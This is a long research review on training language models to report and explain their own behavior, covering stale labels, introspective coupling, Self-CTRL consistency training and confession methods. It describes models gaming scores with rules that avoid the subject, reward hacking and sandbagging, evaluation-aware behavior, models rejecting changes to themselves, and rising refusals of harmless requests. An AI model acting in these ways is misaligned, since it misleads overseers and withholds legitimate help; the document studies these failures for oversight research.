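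### What the labels cost

Labels are cheap when one response is enough, but expensive when they must show how often a model does something or what makes it do so. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, at $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. They measured behavior with 30 responses per prompt for testing and 10 for training. For a behavior that occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with 30 responses each, and about 22 with 10. For the test questions, they therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by at most 15.

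Using a single response as the label saves money but can misrepresent the behavior. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time always refuses it at temperature 0. The label is then "refuse", and training pushes the model to predict a refusal with certainty.

With shared weights, this can also change the behavior. In the earlier example with three weights, the refusal rate drifted from 60% to 64.8% when the label was the recorded rate of 60%. If the label is always "refuse", the prediction keeps rising, and the shared weight raises the refusal rate with it. The model refuses 82% of the time when the prediction reaches 90%, and 94% of the time when it reaches 99%. The model moves toward the same uniform behavior as under joint training, although the labels are frozen and nothing rewards predictability. An entropy check at temperature 0 would miss this change, because the most likely response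 was a refusal all along. Recording responses at temperature 1 avoids the bias, since the labels then average 60% refusals over many samples.

Labels also go out of date as the model trains. Blandfort and Pawar measured this for a model's bias toward "yes", which is how much more often it claims a trait when doing so requires answering "yes" rather than "no". One round of training on rates moved this bias by 4 percentage points in DeepSeek, 5 in Gemma, 12 in Qwen2.5-72B and 27 in Llama. Afterward, Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior but only 0.85 with its new behavior, so a developer who checked them against the training records would have overestimated its self-knowledge.

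Llama doesn't fit this pattern. In Blandfort and Pawar's table, its predictions correlate better with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74), although they describe it as the model that partly reports what it used to be. Guo and colleagues also found that self-reports can follow a change that the training labels don't contain. A developer therefore has to record the trained model's behavior again to find out whether its predictions are outdated.

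## Experiments on behavior that drifts away from its snapshot

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, writes that when labels go out of date, researchers can generate new ones throughout training, replace them now and then, or keep the old ones and hope that behavior doesn't shift too much. (The essay is dated 2024 but discusses research from late 2025.) In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo and colleagues, including Li, kept the old labels. After training, the models described their current behavior more accurately than the behavior recorded in the labels.

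### Would the answer change without the hint?

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to each question and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that the answer would change to B. An explanation counts as correct only if it correctly states both whether the answer would change and what it would be without the hint.

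Two other tasks had the same form. In one, the model judged whether people in Reddit posts had behaved badly, and predicted how its verdict would change without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). In the other, the system prompt described the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher, and the model predicted whether it would refuse or comply without that description.

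The snapshot's responses supplied all the labels. The loss was

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))],

where p₀ is the snapshot and p is the model in training. The left term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the recorded explanation e after the question q. The right term is the behavior anchor, which covers answers y to ordinary prompts x. Its weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

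After training, the researchers ran the model again with and without each hint to work out what the correct explanations would now be. They then measured how often the same explanations matched the snapshot's behavior and how often they matched the model's current behavior. They measured drift separately, counting a question as unchanged only if the model gave the same answer as the snapshot both with and without the hint.

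### Explanations that fit the new behavior

On held-out hint questions, the anchored model's explanations matched its current behavior about 88% of the time and the snapshot's behavior 78.5% of the time. Without explanation training, Qwen3-8B scored 14% to 18% across the three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

The difference between 88% and 78.5% comes entirely from questions where the correct explanation differs between the snapshot and the trained model. On those questions, the explanation fit the trained model's current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. The refusal task was harder because a judge model had to classify free-form responses. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. They also found it on the hint task in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

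The effect is easy to overestimate. The 9.5-point gap, with predictions matching current behavior in 79% of disagreements, implies that the old and current labels differed on only about 12% to 16% of the questions. Most of the 88% accuracy comes from questions where the old label was still correct.

Without the anchor, the result reversed, and explanations fit the snapshot better than they fit current behavior. Behavior also drifted much further. During training, the share of questions on which both answers still matched the snapshot's answers settled at about 86% with the anchor and fell to about 54% without it.

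Most of the unanchored drift happened in the first 1,000 steps, and almost all of it was in the answers given with the hint present, possibly because the explanation has to name the hint-free answer while the hint is present. A model trained to do this may start giving the hint-free answer when it answers the question with the hint present, since the same weights produce the explanation and the answer. Hints would then influence it less, and "my answer would change" would no longer be true. Guo and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis.

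### How much an anchor holds in place

Even with the anchor, the model gave both of the snapshot's answers on only about 80% of held-out questions. Karvonen and colleagues got a much more reassuring result with a similar penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits and applied a KL penalty on ordinary chat data to 1% of training samples. The trained model's divergence from the original was 0.03, about what rounding the weights to 4 bits would cause.

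The two results don't necessarily conflict. An average divergence of 0.03 can still change an answer when two options are nearly tied, and Guo and colleagues required two matching answers per question. They also trained all the weights, while Karvonen and colleagues trained a small adapter. A developer who reports only a KL divergence may miss changed answers, especially on the nearly tied questions that self-prediction is supposed to help with.

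Karvonen and colleagues recommend adding such training after all other post-training, because it would barely change the finished model's ordinary behavior and would keep its labels up to date. In their experiments, the anchor didn't make the model's predictions more accurate, so stale labels apparently weren't what limited accuracy.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports larger changes with a different method of limiting drift. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own responses. They also used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses to ordinary prompts and learns to give them the same probabilities as the original model would. They then drew new responses to 120 prompts from the training data and checked whether the old labels still applied. Only 70% of the labels about upcoming responses still applied, as did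 34% of the labels about responses written under a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a certain tone. The median response length fell from 178 to 140 words in the first group and from 462 to 314 in the second.

Some of these mismatches may not be drift. A hidden-instruction label describes one particular response, so a fresh response from the original model might not fit it either. Isolating the effect of training would require resampling the original model too.

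The same experiments show that behavior can drift while its average stays stable. The researchers tested whether the model would lie by changing its answer to a science question when the prompt added a dangerous context. Across 4,157 pairs of questions and contexts, the number of lies fell from 46 before training to 37 after. But the trained model lied at least once on 29 questions, and it had not lied on 14 of them before training.

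### How closely the labels must match

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how closely the labels match the model's behavior during training. They tested this in several ways on the hint task.

The first experiment varied the anchor's weight λ over five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared at about λ = 0.005 and persisted at higher values. The match between the model's behavior and the snapshot's rose sharply at about the same value. This fits the hypothesis, but a stronger anchor keeps the model close to both the snapshot and the labels, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters.

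To separate them, the researchers generated new labels at every training step. A fraction ν of the labels described the model's current behavior, and the rest were random wrong answers. The model's behavior matched the snapshot's on about half the questions regardless of ν. Explanations fit the current behavior better than the snapshot's when ν was at least 0.7. When ν was 0.6 or below, their fit to both fell sharply.

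So a model can learn to describe itself after drifting far from the snapshot, even with up to 30% of its labels wrong. This is weaker evidence about outdated labels, because most labels in the successful runs described current behavior, and it isn't surprising that the explanations did too.

The next experiment replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, while the anchor still held behavior close to the original Qwen. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained model's explanations fit its own current behavior better than they fit either Llama or the original Qwen. However, their match to current behavior fell from 88% to 69%.

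A label agreement of 53% is well below the 70% threshold from the relabeling experiment. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues ran the relabeling experiment at five times their usual rate, because at the usual rate even a large share of wrong labels did little damage. Llama's errors also aren't random, since two models can get the same questions wrong for the same reasons. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to one training setup, and a developer can't use it as a general safety margin.

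### Did behavior become easier to explain?

Guo and colleagues made two checks on the hint task to see whether the trained model had simply become more predictable.

The researchers first checked whether the model's behavior had become uniform. They sorted it into eight categories, and each kept roughly the same share as before training. They also computed F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most cases of one kind and raises few false alarms. A model that always gave the same reply would score zero for either "would change" or "would not change", but both scores were above 88% when measured against current behavior.

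Like the entropy check of Binder and colleagues, this rules out uniform behavior but not a crude rule that preserves the proportions.

The second check used an outside explainer. Call the original model A and the trained model B. The researchers took a fresh copy of A and trained it on B's behavior and on the correct explanations of that behavior. If B had become easier to explain, this new model, C, should have learned to explain B better than B had learned to explain A. Both scores were 78.5%:

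| Explainer | Source of its training labels | Behavior it has to explain | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | 78.5% |
| C | B | B | 78.5% |
| B | A | B | about 88% |

B also explained its own behavior better than C explained B's behavior, although only C had learned from labels about B. Guo and colleagues conclude that B's behavior didn't become easier to learn and that B has a specific advantage in explaining it.

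The comparison is informative, but the two explainers' tasks may not have been equally hard. B and C both started as copies of A. B's starting weights therefore already contained the behavior it had to explain, whereas C also had to learn how B differed from A. That should have made C's task harder. A tie could therefore mean that B's behavior was somewhat easier to explain than A's, which offset C's worse starting point.

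The other problem is that C drifted too. Its explanations fit its own current behavior better than they fit B's, just as B's explanations fit B better than A. So C's 78.5% partly reflects its tendency to describe its own behavior, and an outside explainer without that tendency might have done better. A cleaner test would train one copy of an unrelated model on A's labels and another on B's, and measure each against the behavior in its own labels.

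Experiments with unrelated models give less reason to expect that a model has an advantage in explaining its own behavior. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage. A stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behavior better than Llama could, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage on one task. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Neither result directly contradicts coupling, because coupling compares how well one model's explanations fit two versions of its behavior. But both suggest that the gap between B and C might shrink if C were a different model.

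Training on self-reports may also make a model's bad behavior easier for outside methods to detect. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, every such method worked better on average on the trained model. For an external model that saw only transcripts, AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one) rose from 0.828 to 0.848. The increase was larger on sycophancy, from 0.697 to 0.799, though the sets of test cases differed.

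The researchers offer three possible explanations. The model's behavior may have become easier to recognize, its ability to report on itself may have spread to ordinary conversation, or its internal activations may have become easier to decode. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The small average gain for the transcript reader suggests that more recognizable behavior isn't the main cause, but the sycophancy result doesn't rule it out. Blandfort and Pawar found a clearer case of behavior becoming easier to recognize, in which it drifted toward that of other models.

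### Which one moved?

Even a perfect outside-explainer test would leave another possibility open. Behavior could move to fit the model's explanations without becoming any simpler.

Suppose a model's explanations match the snapshot on 80 of 100 test questions. Training then changes the model's behavior on 10 of the other 20 to match what the explanations had wrongly stated. The explanations now match current behavior on 90 questions and the snapshot on 80, and they match current behavior on all 10 questions where the two differ. These numbers resemble the real ones. If the 10 changes are scattered among different answers, the category shares stay the same and the new behavior is no easier for an outside explainer to learn.

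Frozen labels don't reward a model for changing its behavior to match its explanations, but shared weights could cause this as a side effect. Shared weights could also make behavior and explanations change together, without either change causing the other. The checks for gaming can't distinguish these two cases from explanations that change to match behavior.

In several other experiments, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on Llama's explanations, which should have made it behave more like Llama if explanations pulled behavior strongly toward themselves. But whatever the share of Llama labels, the model's behavior matched the original Qwen's on about 80% of questions and Llama's on about 55%. This counts against a strong pull toward the labels. It is less informative about a pull toward the model's own explanations, which differed from Llama's labels, and the anchor would have resisted either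 pull.

The best evidence that explanations can change along with behavior comes from an experiment with invented facts. The researchers wrote nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a certain crystal, and trained the model to give arbitrary answers to them. At the same time, they trained it to explain its behavior on ordinary hint questions, but never showed it an explanation for a nonsense question. It still correctly explained its behavior on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions explained this new behavior only at chance level.

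Here the explanations clearly had to adapt to the arbitrary answers, because those answers came from separate training data. The model also explained its behavior on 79.8% of nonsense questions that it had never seen. It usually followed the hint on these questions, so it had to report which answer it would have picked without the hint, even though no answer was correct.

The form of the task makes this easier. Much of a correct explanation is the answer the model would give without the hint, which it can find by answering the question and ignoring the hint. If the model learns a new answer, it can use that answer in its explanation too. It cannot use this method to report how often it refuses or how strongly flattery affects it.

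Coupling also held under more realistic changes. The researchers mixed explanation training with real chat logs, unusually warm responses, web text or blunt refusals. All four mixtures changed the model's behavior, and each time its explanations fit the new behavior better than they fit the snapshot's behavior. They also fit the new behavior better than explanations from a model trained without the extra data. That second model had no way to learn about the changes, so this comparison shows only that the explanations had adapted, not that the first model had privileged access.

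To look for a mechanism, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They paired questions that had the same hint but different correct explanations, such as "would change" for one and "would not change" for the other. They copied activations from one question's run into the other's, at one layer and one token at a time. For each layer and token, they measured how far the patch moved the model's answer and its explanation toward those of the other question.

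The correlation between these two effects was 0.89 in the anchored model, 0.53 in the unanchored model and 0.20 in the original. Training with an anchor seems to make the model use the same internal computation for its explanations as for its behavior. This explains how explanations and behavior can change together, but a correlation in the finished model doesn't show which changed first during training.

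The result was also less consistent for the answer without the hint, which is the one the explanation has to name. Patches had correlated effects only when they moved the explanation from "would not change" to "would change". The researchers had to patch tokens that the paired prompts didn't share, which adds noise, and they don't explain the asymmetry.

Training a model on descriptions of itself can also change what it later says. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on descriptions of what they are. Even descriptions without preferences or goals changed the preferences the models stated. Some models became more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of being copied. The study measured choices in written scenarios, so it doesn't show that the models would act differently elsewhere.

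Li wants behavior and explanations to influence each other. Behavior that has to fit an explanation should become more predictable, and a developer could then change a model's behavior by changing what it states about itself. That influence would be a problem for a developer who wants self-reports without altered behavior. Researchers could get direct evidence of the direction of influence by saving many checkpoints and recording, for each question, whether the behavior or the explanation changed first. The training curves that Guo and colleagues report are averages over questions, so they can't show which changed first.

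### Where coupling fails

The learning-rate experiment contradicts the main hypothesis. If coupling depends on labels that stay close to the model's behavior, it should weaken as the model drifts. Guo and colleagues tried six learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Higher rates caused more drift but also a wider gap in favor of current behavior, and the lowest rate produced no gap. An earlier abstract of the work, on a conference site, says that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay similar enough to behavior. The full paper calls agreement an important factor and presents the learning-rate result as an open problem.

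The gap may have widened partly because more drift creates more questions where old and new behavior call for different explanations, and only those questions can contribute to the gap. This would widen it even if the model favored its current behavior no more often on those questions. A wider gap also doesn't mean better self-reports, since higher learning rates lowered the match with both versions of the behavior. The usual rate of 0.00001 generally gave the most accurate explanations.

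Coupling also depends on how many weights training can adjust. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. A number called the rank sets the size of these matrices. On the hint task with Qwen3-8B, coupling was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and grew as the rank rose to 256. Behavior drifted at every rank, though less than in full fine-tuning.

Developers often use lower ranks. Karvonen and colleagues used 64 for the same model, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used 32 for a larger one. The required rank may differ with the model and the task, so both projects may still have had coupling. But a developer who uses a low-rank adapter to limit drift may still get some drift, with no coupling to compensate for it.

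The training data must also contain enough variety in outcomes, or a model can score well by always predicting no change. In the refusal data, removing the system prompt rarely turned a compliant response into a refusal, and the model never learned to predict these reversals, which may be the cases an auditor is looking for.

Each model in the study learned one kind of explanation, with a fixed wording and a known cue. Karvonen and colleagues call such hint tasks narrow and cite another training method whose benefit fell from 35 percentage points on hint questions to 2 on more general benchmark questions. Nobody has shown that coupling extends to open-ended questions about a model's behavior.

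Guo and colleagues tested the general abilities of two of the models that had trained on additional text. Most scores fell by no more than about two points, and some rose. But the model trained on both refusal explanations and web text lost 6.7 points on a test of truthfulness and about 5 on grade-school math. The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from the explanations and how much from the web text.

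### What stale labels cost

Where coupling occurs, a developer doesn't need to replace all the training labels whenever behavior shifts. The hint task had 14,042 questions, nine-tenths of them for training, and labeling each question takes one response with the hint and one without. Replacing all the training labels therefore takes about 25,000 responses, while updating only the test labels takes about 2,800.

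The test labels do need updating. Testing against the old labels would have underestimated the model's self-knowledge by almost ten points in Guo and colleagues' main experiment, and overestimated Qwen's in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. A developer can't know in advance whether old labels will make the estimate too low or too high.

Freezing a snapshot therefore keeps the labels constant, but the behavior that the model learns to describe can still change. Coupling helps if the developer plans to deploy the trained model, because the reports fit the model that people will use, but it makes the reports worse if the snapshot stays in service and the trained copy only answers questions about it. On the hint questions where the correct explanation differed between the two models, the copy described its own behavior 79% of the time.

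## Reinforcement learning that updates only the self-report

A developer can compare each self-report with what the model does at that point in training, rather than with old labels. Pres and colleagues do this in Self-CTRL (Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning), which can update the self-report, the behavior or both. Labels made this way never go out of date, but they nearly doubled the drift in the earlier example with three weights.

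### How Self-CTRL works

Each training example pairs a request with a question about how the model handles requests of that kind. The model answers the two in separate conversations. To update the self-report, the algorithm

1. takes one response from the current model as a reference, usually the most probable one,
2. samples several candidate self-reports,
3. gives each candidate a consistency score φ for how well it fits the reference, and
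4. makes candidates with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Updates to the behavior instead use several candidate responses and one reference self-report. As before, the score updates only self-reports at λ = 0 and only responses at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, it updates both equally.

In the one-sided settings, a penalty limits changes to the other side. At λ = 0, this penalty is a behavior anchor. Before training, the original model writes one response to each training prompt, and the loss rises if those responses become less likely. Averaged over many such responses, the penalty equals the KL divergence from the original model up to a constant. Self-CTRL therefore uses fresh labels with a fixed anchor. Guo and colleagues kept both fixed, and their models' explanations followed the models' changing behavior.

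Fresh labels take more computation, because the model has to keep responding to the requests throughout training. They also make a rising score harder to interpret, because the behavior may have become easier to describe.

If the reference is the model's most probable response, the reward can favor a rule that the model always refuses, even when it refuses only some of the time. Recording labels at temperature 0 has the same drawback.

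### A hundred biased coins

In one experiment, Pres and colleagues avoided this drawback by sampling the reference, and they could compute the consistency score exactly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The model learned to write out sequences of flips for every coin, but it learned to state the probability of heads, as a short Python function, for only 50 of them.

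Self-CTRL at λ = 0 then trained the self-reports for 40 of those other 50 coins and left 10 for testing. At each step, the model wrote a sequence of flips and ten candidate functions. If the sequence had h heads and t tails, a function that stated the probability q scored

φ = [h ln q + t ln(1 − q)] / (h + t).

If the model flips 70 heads and 30 tails, φ is −0.69 at q = 0.5, −0.61 at q = 0.7 and −0.76 at q = 0.9. φ is highest when q equals the share of heads in the model's own flips, so training doesn't require the true probability.

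The same formula shows why the update must apply only to the self-report. A sequence with 80 heads and a stated probability of 0.8 scores −0.50, which is higher than the best possible score for a sequence with 70 heads. If training could also change the flips, it would make the coins more lopsided to raise the score.

Pres and colleagues measured the accuracy of the self-reports with R², which is 1 if every stated probability is correct, 0 if the errors are as large as those from stating the average probability for every coin, and negative if they are larger.

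| Coins | Compared with the model's own flips | Compared with the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trained coins, before Self-CTRL | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| 40 trained coins, after Self-CTRL | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 held-out coins, after Self-CTRL | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 10 held-out coins, model trained on true probabilities | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Before Self-CTRL, R² against the model's own flips was 0.24 on the held-out coins. The last row shows a comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins. Self-CTRL did about as well on the held-out coins with true probabilities for only 50, although ten coins are a small test.

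The self-reports were still fairly rough. Since the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, an R² of 0.60 means a typical error of about 15 percentage points, down from about 27. The comparison model, which had seen the answers for the 40 trained coins, got them almost exactly right.

These numbers also suggest that the flips didn't move much toward the self-reports. If they had, R² against the flips should have risen more than R² against the true probabilities. On the trained coins, R² against the flips rose slightly less, by 0.88 compared with 1.00.

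### Rules about refusals

For refusals, Pres and colleagues used a jury, because no formula can check whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language. They took requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow stated principles, and sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy or hate speech. For a given category, the model wrote a rule of two or three sentences stating what it won't write, what it will write, and under what conditions. Eight jurors then judged whether its response to an actual request followed that rule. The jurors were Llama models with different instructions, four favoring a moral theory such as utilitarianism and four opposing one. The score φ was the average probability they gave to "Yes".

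Training used 756 requests from eight categories. Consistency also rose on the two categories held out of training. Comparing the rules with real responses seems to have been essential. A version that judged each rule without a response reached a consistency of only 0.42 on validation requests, compared with 0.84 for Self-CTRL at λ = 0.

To test the rules outside the jury, Pres and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 400 borderline requests and predict whether the trained model would refuse them. Gemini made each prediction with and without the rule. Normalized simulatability gain is the share of Gemini's errors that the rule removes:

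(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

In a second test, Gemini read a rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse under that rule. The table gives the share of these requests that the model refused, its attack success rate on HarmBench (a standard set of harmful requests), and its refusals of ordinary harmless requests.

| | Original model | λ = 0 (rules only) | λ = 0.5 (both) | λ = 1 (responses only) |
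|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Refusals that the rule predicted correctly | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Attack success | 15.0% | below 15.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1–3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

(The study gives 1% as the original model's rate of harmless refusals in one comparison and 3% in another.)

Training the responses left the rules about as unhelpful as before but made the behavior easier to predict without them, which explains the −0.29. Gemini's accuracy without the rule was 73.0% for the original model and 78.5% for the λ = 1 model. Combined with the gains in the table, this puts its accuracy with the rule at about 71% and 72%.

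At λ = 0, Gemini predicted the model's behavior with 73.2% accuracy without the rule, almost the same as for the original model, and about 95% with it. The behavior did not become easier for an outsider to predict, so nearly all of the gain came from the rules. Developers who want this kind of training to leave behavior unchanged would hope for this result.

### Behavior moved anyway

Even so, attack success fell at λ = 0, though by less than in the other settings. The score didn't directly reward refusing harmful requests more often, so the likely cause is that the self-report and the behavior share weights. The trained rules often listed extreme harms, such as instructions for suicide or for making explosives. Training the model to write such rules may also have made it more likely to refuse those requests. Pres and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the behavior moved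 toward the self-report even though training targeted only the self-report.

The behavior anchor couldn't rule this out because it covered only the training prompts, with one recorded response each, and HarmBench contains different and more extreme requests. The model changed little on ordinary requests. It still refused 3% of harmless ones, and its accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original in all settings. The MMLU test used only 200 questions, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

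The choice of checkpoint also depended on the model's behavior, because Pres and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest consistency on validation requests, measured against its own responses. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this can favor a model whose behavior has become easier to describe. Gemini's accuracy without the rule barely changed, which suggests that the effect was small here.

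### Rules that avoid the subject

Blocking the behavior gradient stops a model from raising its score by changing its responses, but the model can still raise it by making its rules easier to satisfy.

One request in the refusal experiment was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. The original model stated a rule about not describing its inner workings and then wrote the policy. None of the eight jurors found the response consistent with the rule. After training at λ = 0, the model still wrote the policy, but the rule it stated for requests about AI and human control now prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. All eight jurors voted that the response followed this rule.

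The jury's instructions should have prevented that vote, since they told jurors to answer "No" if a rule addressed a different topic from the request. But the trained rule began by repeating the name of the category, which may have been enough to make it seem relevant. The same thing happened with a request to check applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit", especially those of minority candidates. The model kept offering to help, while its rule changed from covering discrimination to covering suicide, explosives and the addresses of public figures.

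These rules are true and have some use. A reader who assumes that anything not on the list is allowed will correctly predict that the model writes the policy. If a model complies with most borderline requests, a rule that forbids only extreme ones can predict its behavior well, which may explain part of the 0.81. But an auditor would learn nothing from the rule itself about how the model handles requests to give an AI authority over people.

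The jump from 36% to 92% in correctly predicted refusals is harder to interpret, because each model's rules determined its own test. For requests about existential risk, the λ = 0 rule excluded instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and Gemini turned this into a request for the steps needed to engineer a highly lethal virus. Most models with any safety training would refuse that. The λ = 1 rule excluded detailed plans for technologies such as superintelligent AI, and Gemini turned this into a request for the blueprint of a self-improving AI system, which is a less obvious case for refusal. Gemini had instructions to stay close to the boundary of each rule, but a model whose rules cover only extreme harms still gets an easier test. The borderline requests are a better comparison, since Gemini wrote them without reference to any rule.

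The jury's question also favored lenient rules. Pres and colleagues had wanted jurors to estimate how likely a response was under a rule, as in the coin experiment, where claiming too high or too low a probability lowers the score. But their small judge models gave estimates that varied too little to train on and seemed to reflect whether a response was good rather than what the rule implied. So they asked jurors whether the response complied with the rule, which nearly any response does if the rule forbids almost nothing. They call this change their biggest limitation.

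### Remedies, and a model that never refused

Before adding more structure, Pres and colleagues had seen worse failures, in which models reported the same principle, such as "be safe", for every kind of request. They merged overlapping principles into broader categories so that different requests would call for different rules, and asked for concrete, testable criteria instead of an open description. They also replaced a single judge with the jury, reasoning that a vague rule will satisfy only some moral outlooks, while a precise one should get the same verdict from all of them.

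After these changes, the model no longer gave one answer to everything, but it still fell back on unrelated harms. A jury helps only if its members disagree about the rule in question, and utilitarians and their opponents can agree that a company policy contains no instructions for hacking credit cards. The separate reward for avoiding blanket refusal applied only to responses, so it had no effect at λ = 0.

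Their main recommendation is to train on requests from both sides of each boundary. They reached it after trying the method on Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every request in the training data. The jurors were almost unanimous from the start, and consistency began high and leveled off at around 0.8. The trained rules predicted compliance well but refusals poorly, and the simulatability gain was small.

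Suppose, for example, that a model complies with all 100 training requests about privacy. One candidate rule is that the model refuses to find a private person's address, and another is that it refuses to help with identity theft. If none of the requests is for either, both rules fit every response, whichever is true. The algorithm rewards a candidate only for scoring better than the others in its group, so it cannot favor the true rule.

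Adding requests that the model refuses would separate the two rules, but Pres and colleagues left this to future work. Adding them might also help with the retreating rules, which did so well partly because the model complied with the requests in question. If the model had refused some similar requests, a rule that mentioned only hacking and suicide would not have explained those refusals.

### The case for changing behavior

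A developer may prefer to keep the rule and change the response. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models come from training that scores one output at a time. Such training never compares what a model says about itself with what it does elsewhere. They note that judging whether two outputs agree is often easier than specifying the right behavior directly, and that models often claim to behave better than they do, so these claims can serve as training targets. If a model can also describe its own failures, developers can train on those descriptions to correct the failures.

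They would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that consistently explains its own behavior, because it could be used in high-stakes settings where people can't trust current systems. In this view, becoming more predictable is one of the benefits of the training.

The λ = 1 results support part of this argument. Successful attacks nearly disappeared, and the model refused to write the policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control. But the stated rules may have contributed little. Pres and colleagues also trained a model with a reward based only on whether it would endorse its own response, without any rule. That model refused slightly more of the requests that its rules said it would refuse than the λ = 1 model did, and its behavior was even easier to predict without the rule (81.5%, compared with 78.5%). They suggest that satisfying a vague rule pushes a model toward generic good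 behavior instead of behavior specific to the rule. If so, developers couldn't rely on editing a model's claims about itself to steer its behavior in detail.

Pres and colleagues worry that this training could discourage strategies that are hard to verbalize, and one of their examples suggests how. A user writing a story about a bullied girl asked for clever but harsh comebacks. The original model supplied some, but the λ = 1 model refused to write anything that promotes aggression or cruelty, "even in fictional contexts", and offered alternatives. Distinguishing a novelist from a bully may depend on many small cues that no three-sentence rule can list, and a model that has to follow such a rule may stop using them. This loss may partly explain the rise in refusals of harmless requests, but MMLU's multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal it.

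*Position* also raises the worry that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognize when it is being evaluated and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. This assumes that the training makes self-reports faithful, but the retreating rules had perfect consistency scores and still left out what an auditor would most want to know.

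The same paper suggests alternating between updating the self-report and updating the behavior. Each step would update only one of them, but a full cycle would change both, so alternating protects the behavior no better than joint training does.

### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI has applied one-sided training to models' reports about their past behavior. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method in which a model first completes a task and receives a reward for its answer. The model is then asked for a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the confession reveals does not change the reward for the answer.

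This separation matters because a model could otherwise earn more reward by denying what it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 point for code that passes the tests without doing the job, and another point if its confession convinces the confession judge. An honest admission convinces the judge 90% of the time and a denial 50% of the time. If the model keeps the point for its answer either way, its expected total is 1.9 for admitting and 1.5 for denying. If admitting cancels that point, the expected total for admitting falls to 0.9, while denying still gives 1.5.

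The reward for the confession also must not train the answer, because the model could then learn to behave in ways that are easier to report. Barak and colleagues expect blatant, deliberate violations to be the easiest to confess convincingly, since the model can point to clear evidence, so the reward could favor those violations.

The method relies on the hypothesis that honesty is usually the easiest way to satisfy the confession judge, even a weak one. OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these violations in the answers. But the model's confessions about them, which were trained with the same weak judge, kept getting more accurate and approached 100% accuracy. The judge could confirm errors described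 in a confession even though it couldn't find them by itself.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run, on types of misbehavior that weren't part of the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it more often named the instruction it had broken and less often said it was unsure. When it hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference. Results got worse on one test, for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In most of the failed confessions on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a score that would have prevented its deployment.

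Confessions were also less reliable when the model had broken an instruction because it was confused. Since they follow a fixed structure, they may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

A confession can't influence the answer it describes, because the model has already finished that answer. But the same weights produce both, so training the confession can change how the model answers later tasks. Barak and colleagues see the shared weights as an advantage, because the confession can draw on the internal activations from writing the answer.

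### Separate credit for confidence

Researchers have measured such side effects most directly in confidence training, where combining the correctness and confidence rewards can reduce accuracy. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues put a marker between the answer and the stated confidence. The correctness reward updates only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward updates only those after it.

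Merging the two rewards, instead of crediting answers and self-reports separately, lowered the accuracy of the math answers and doubled the calibration error of the self-reports, from 0.128 to 0.258.

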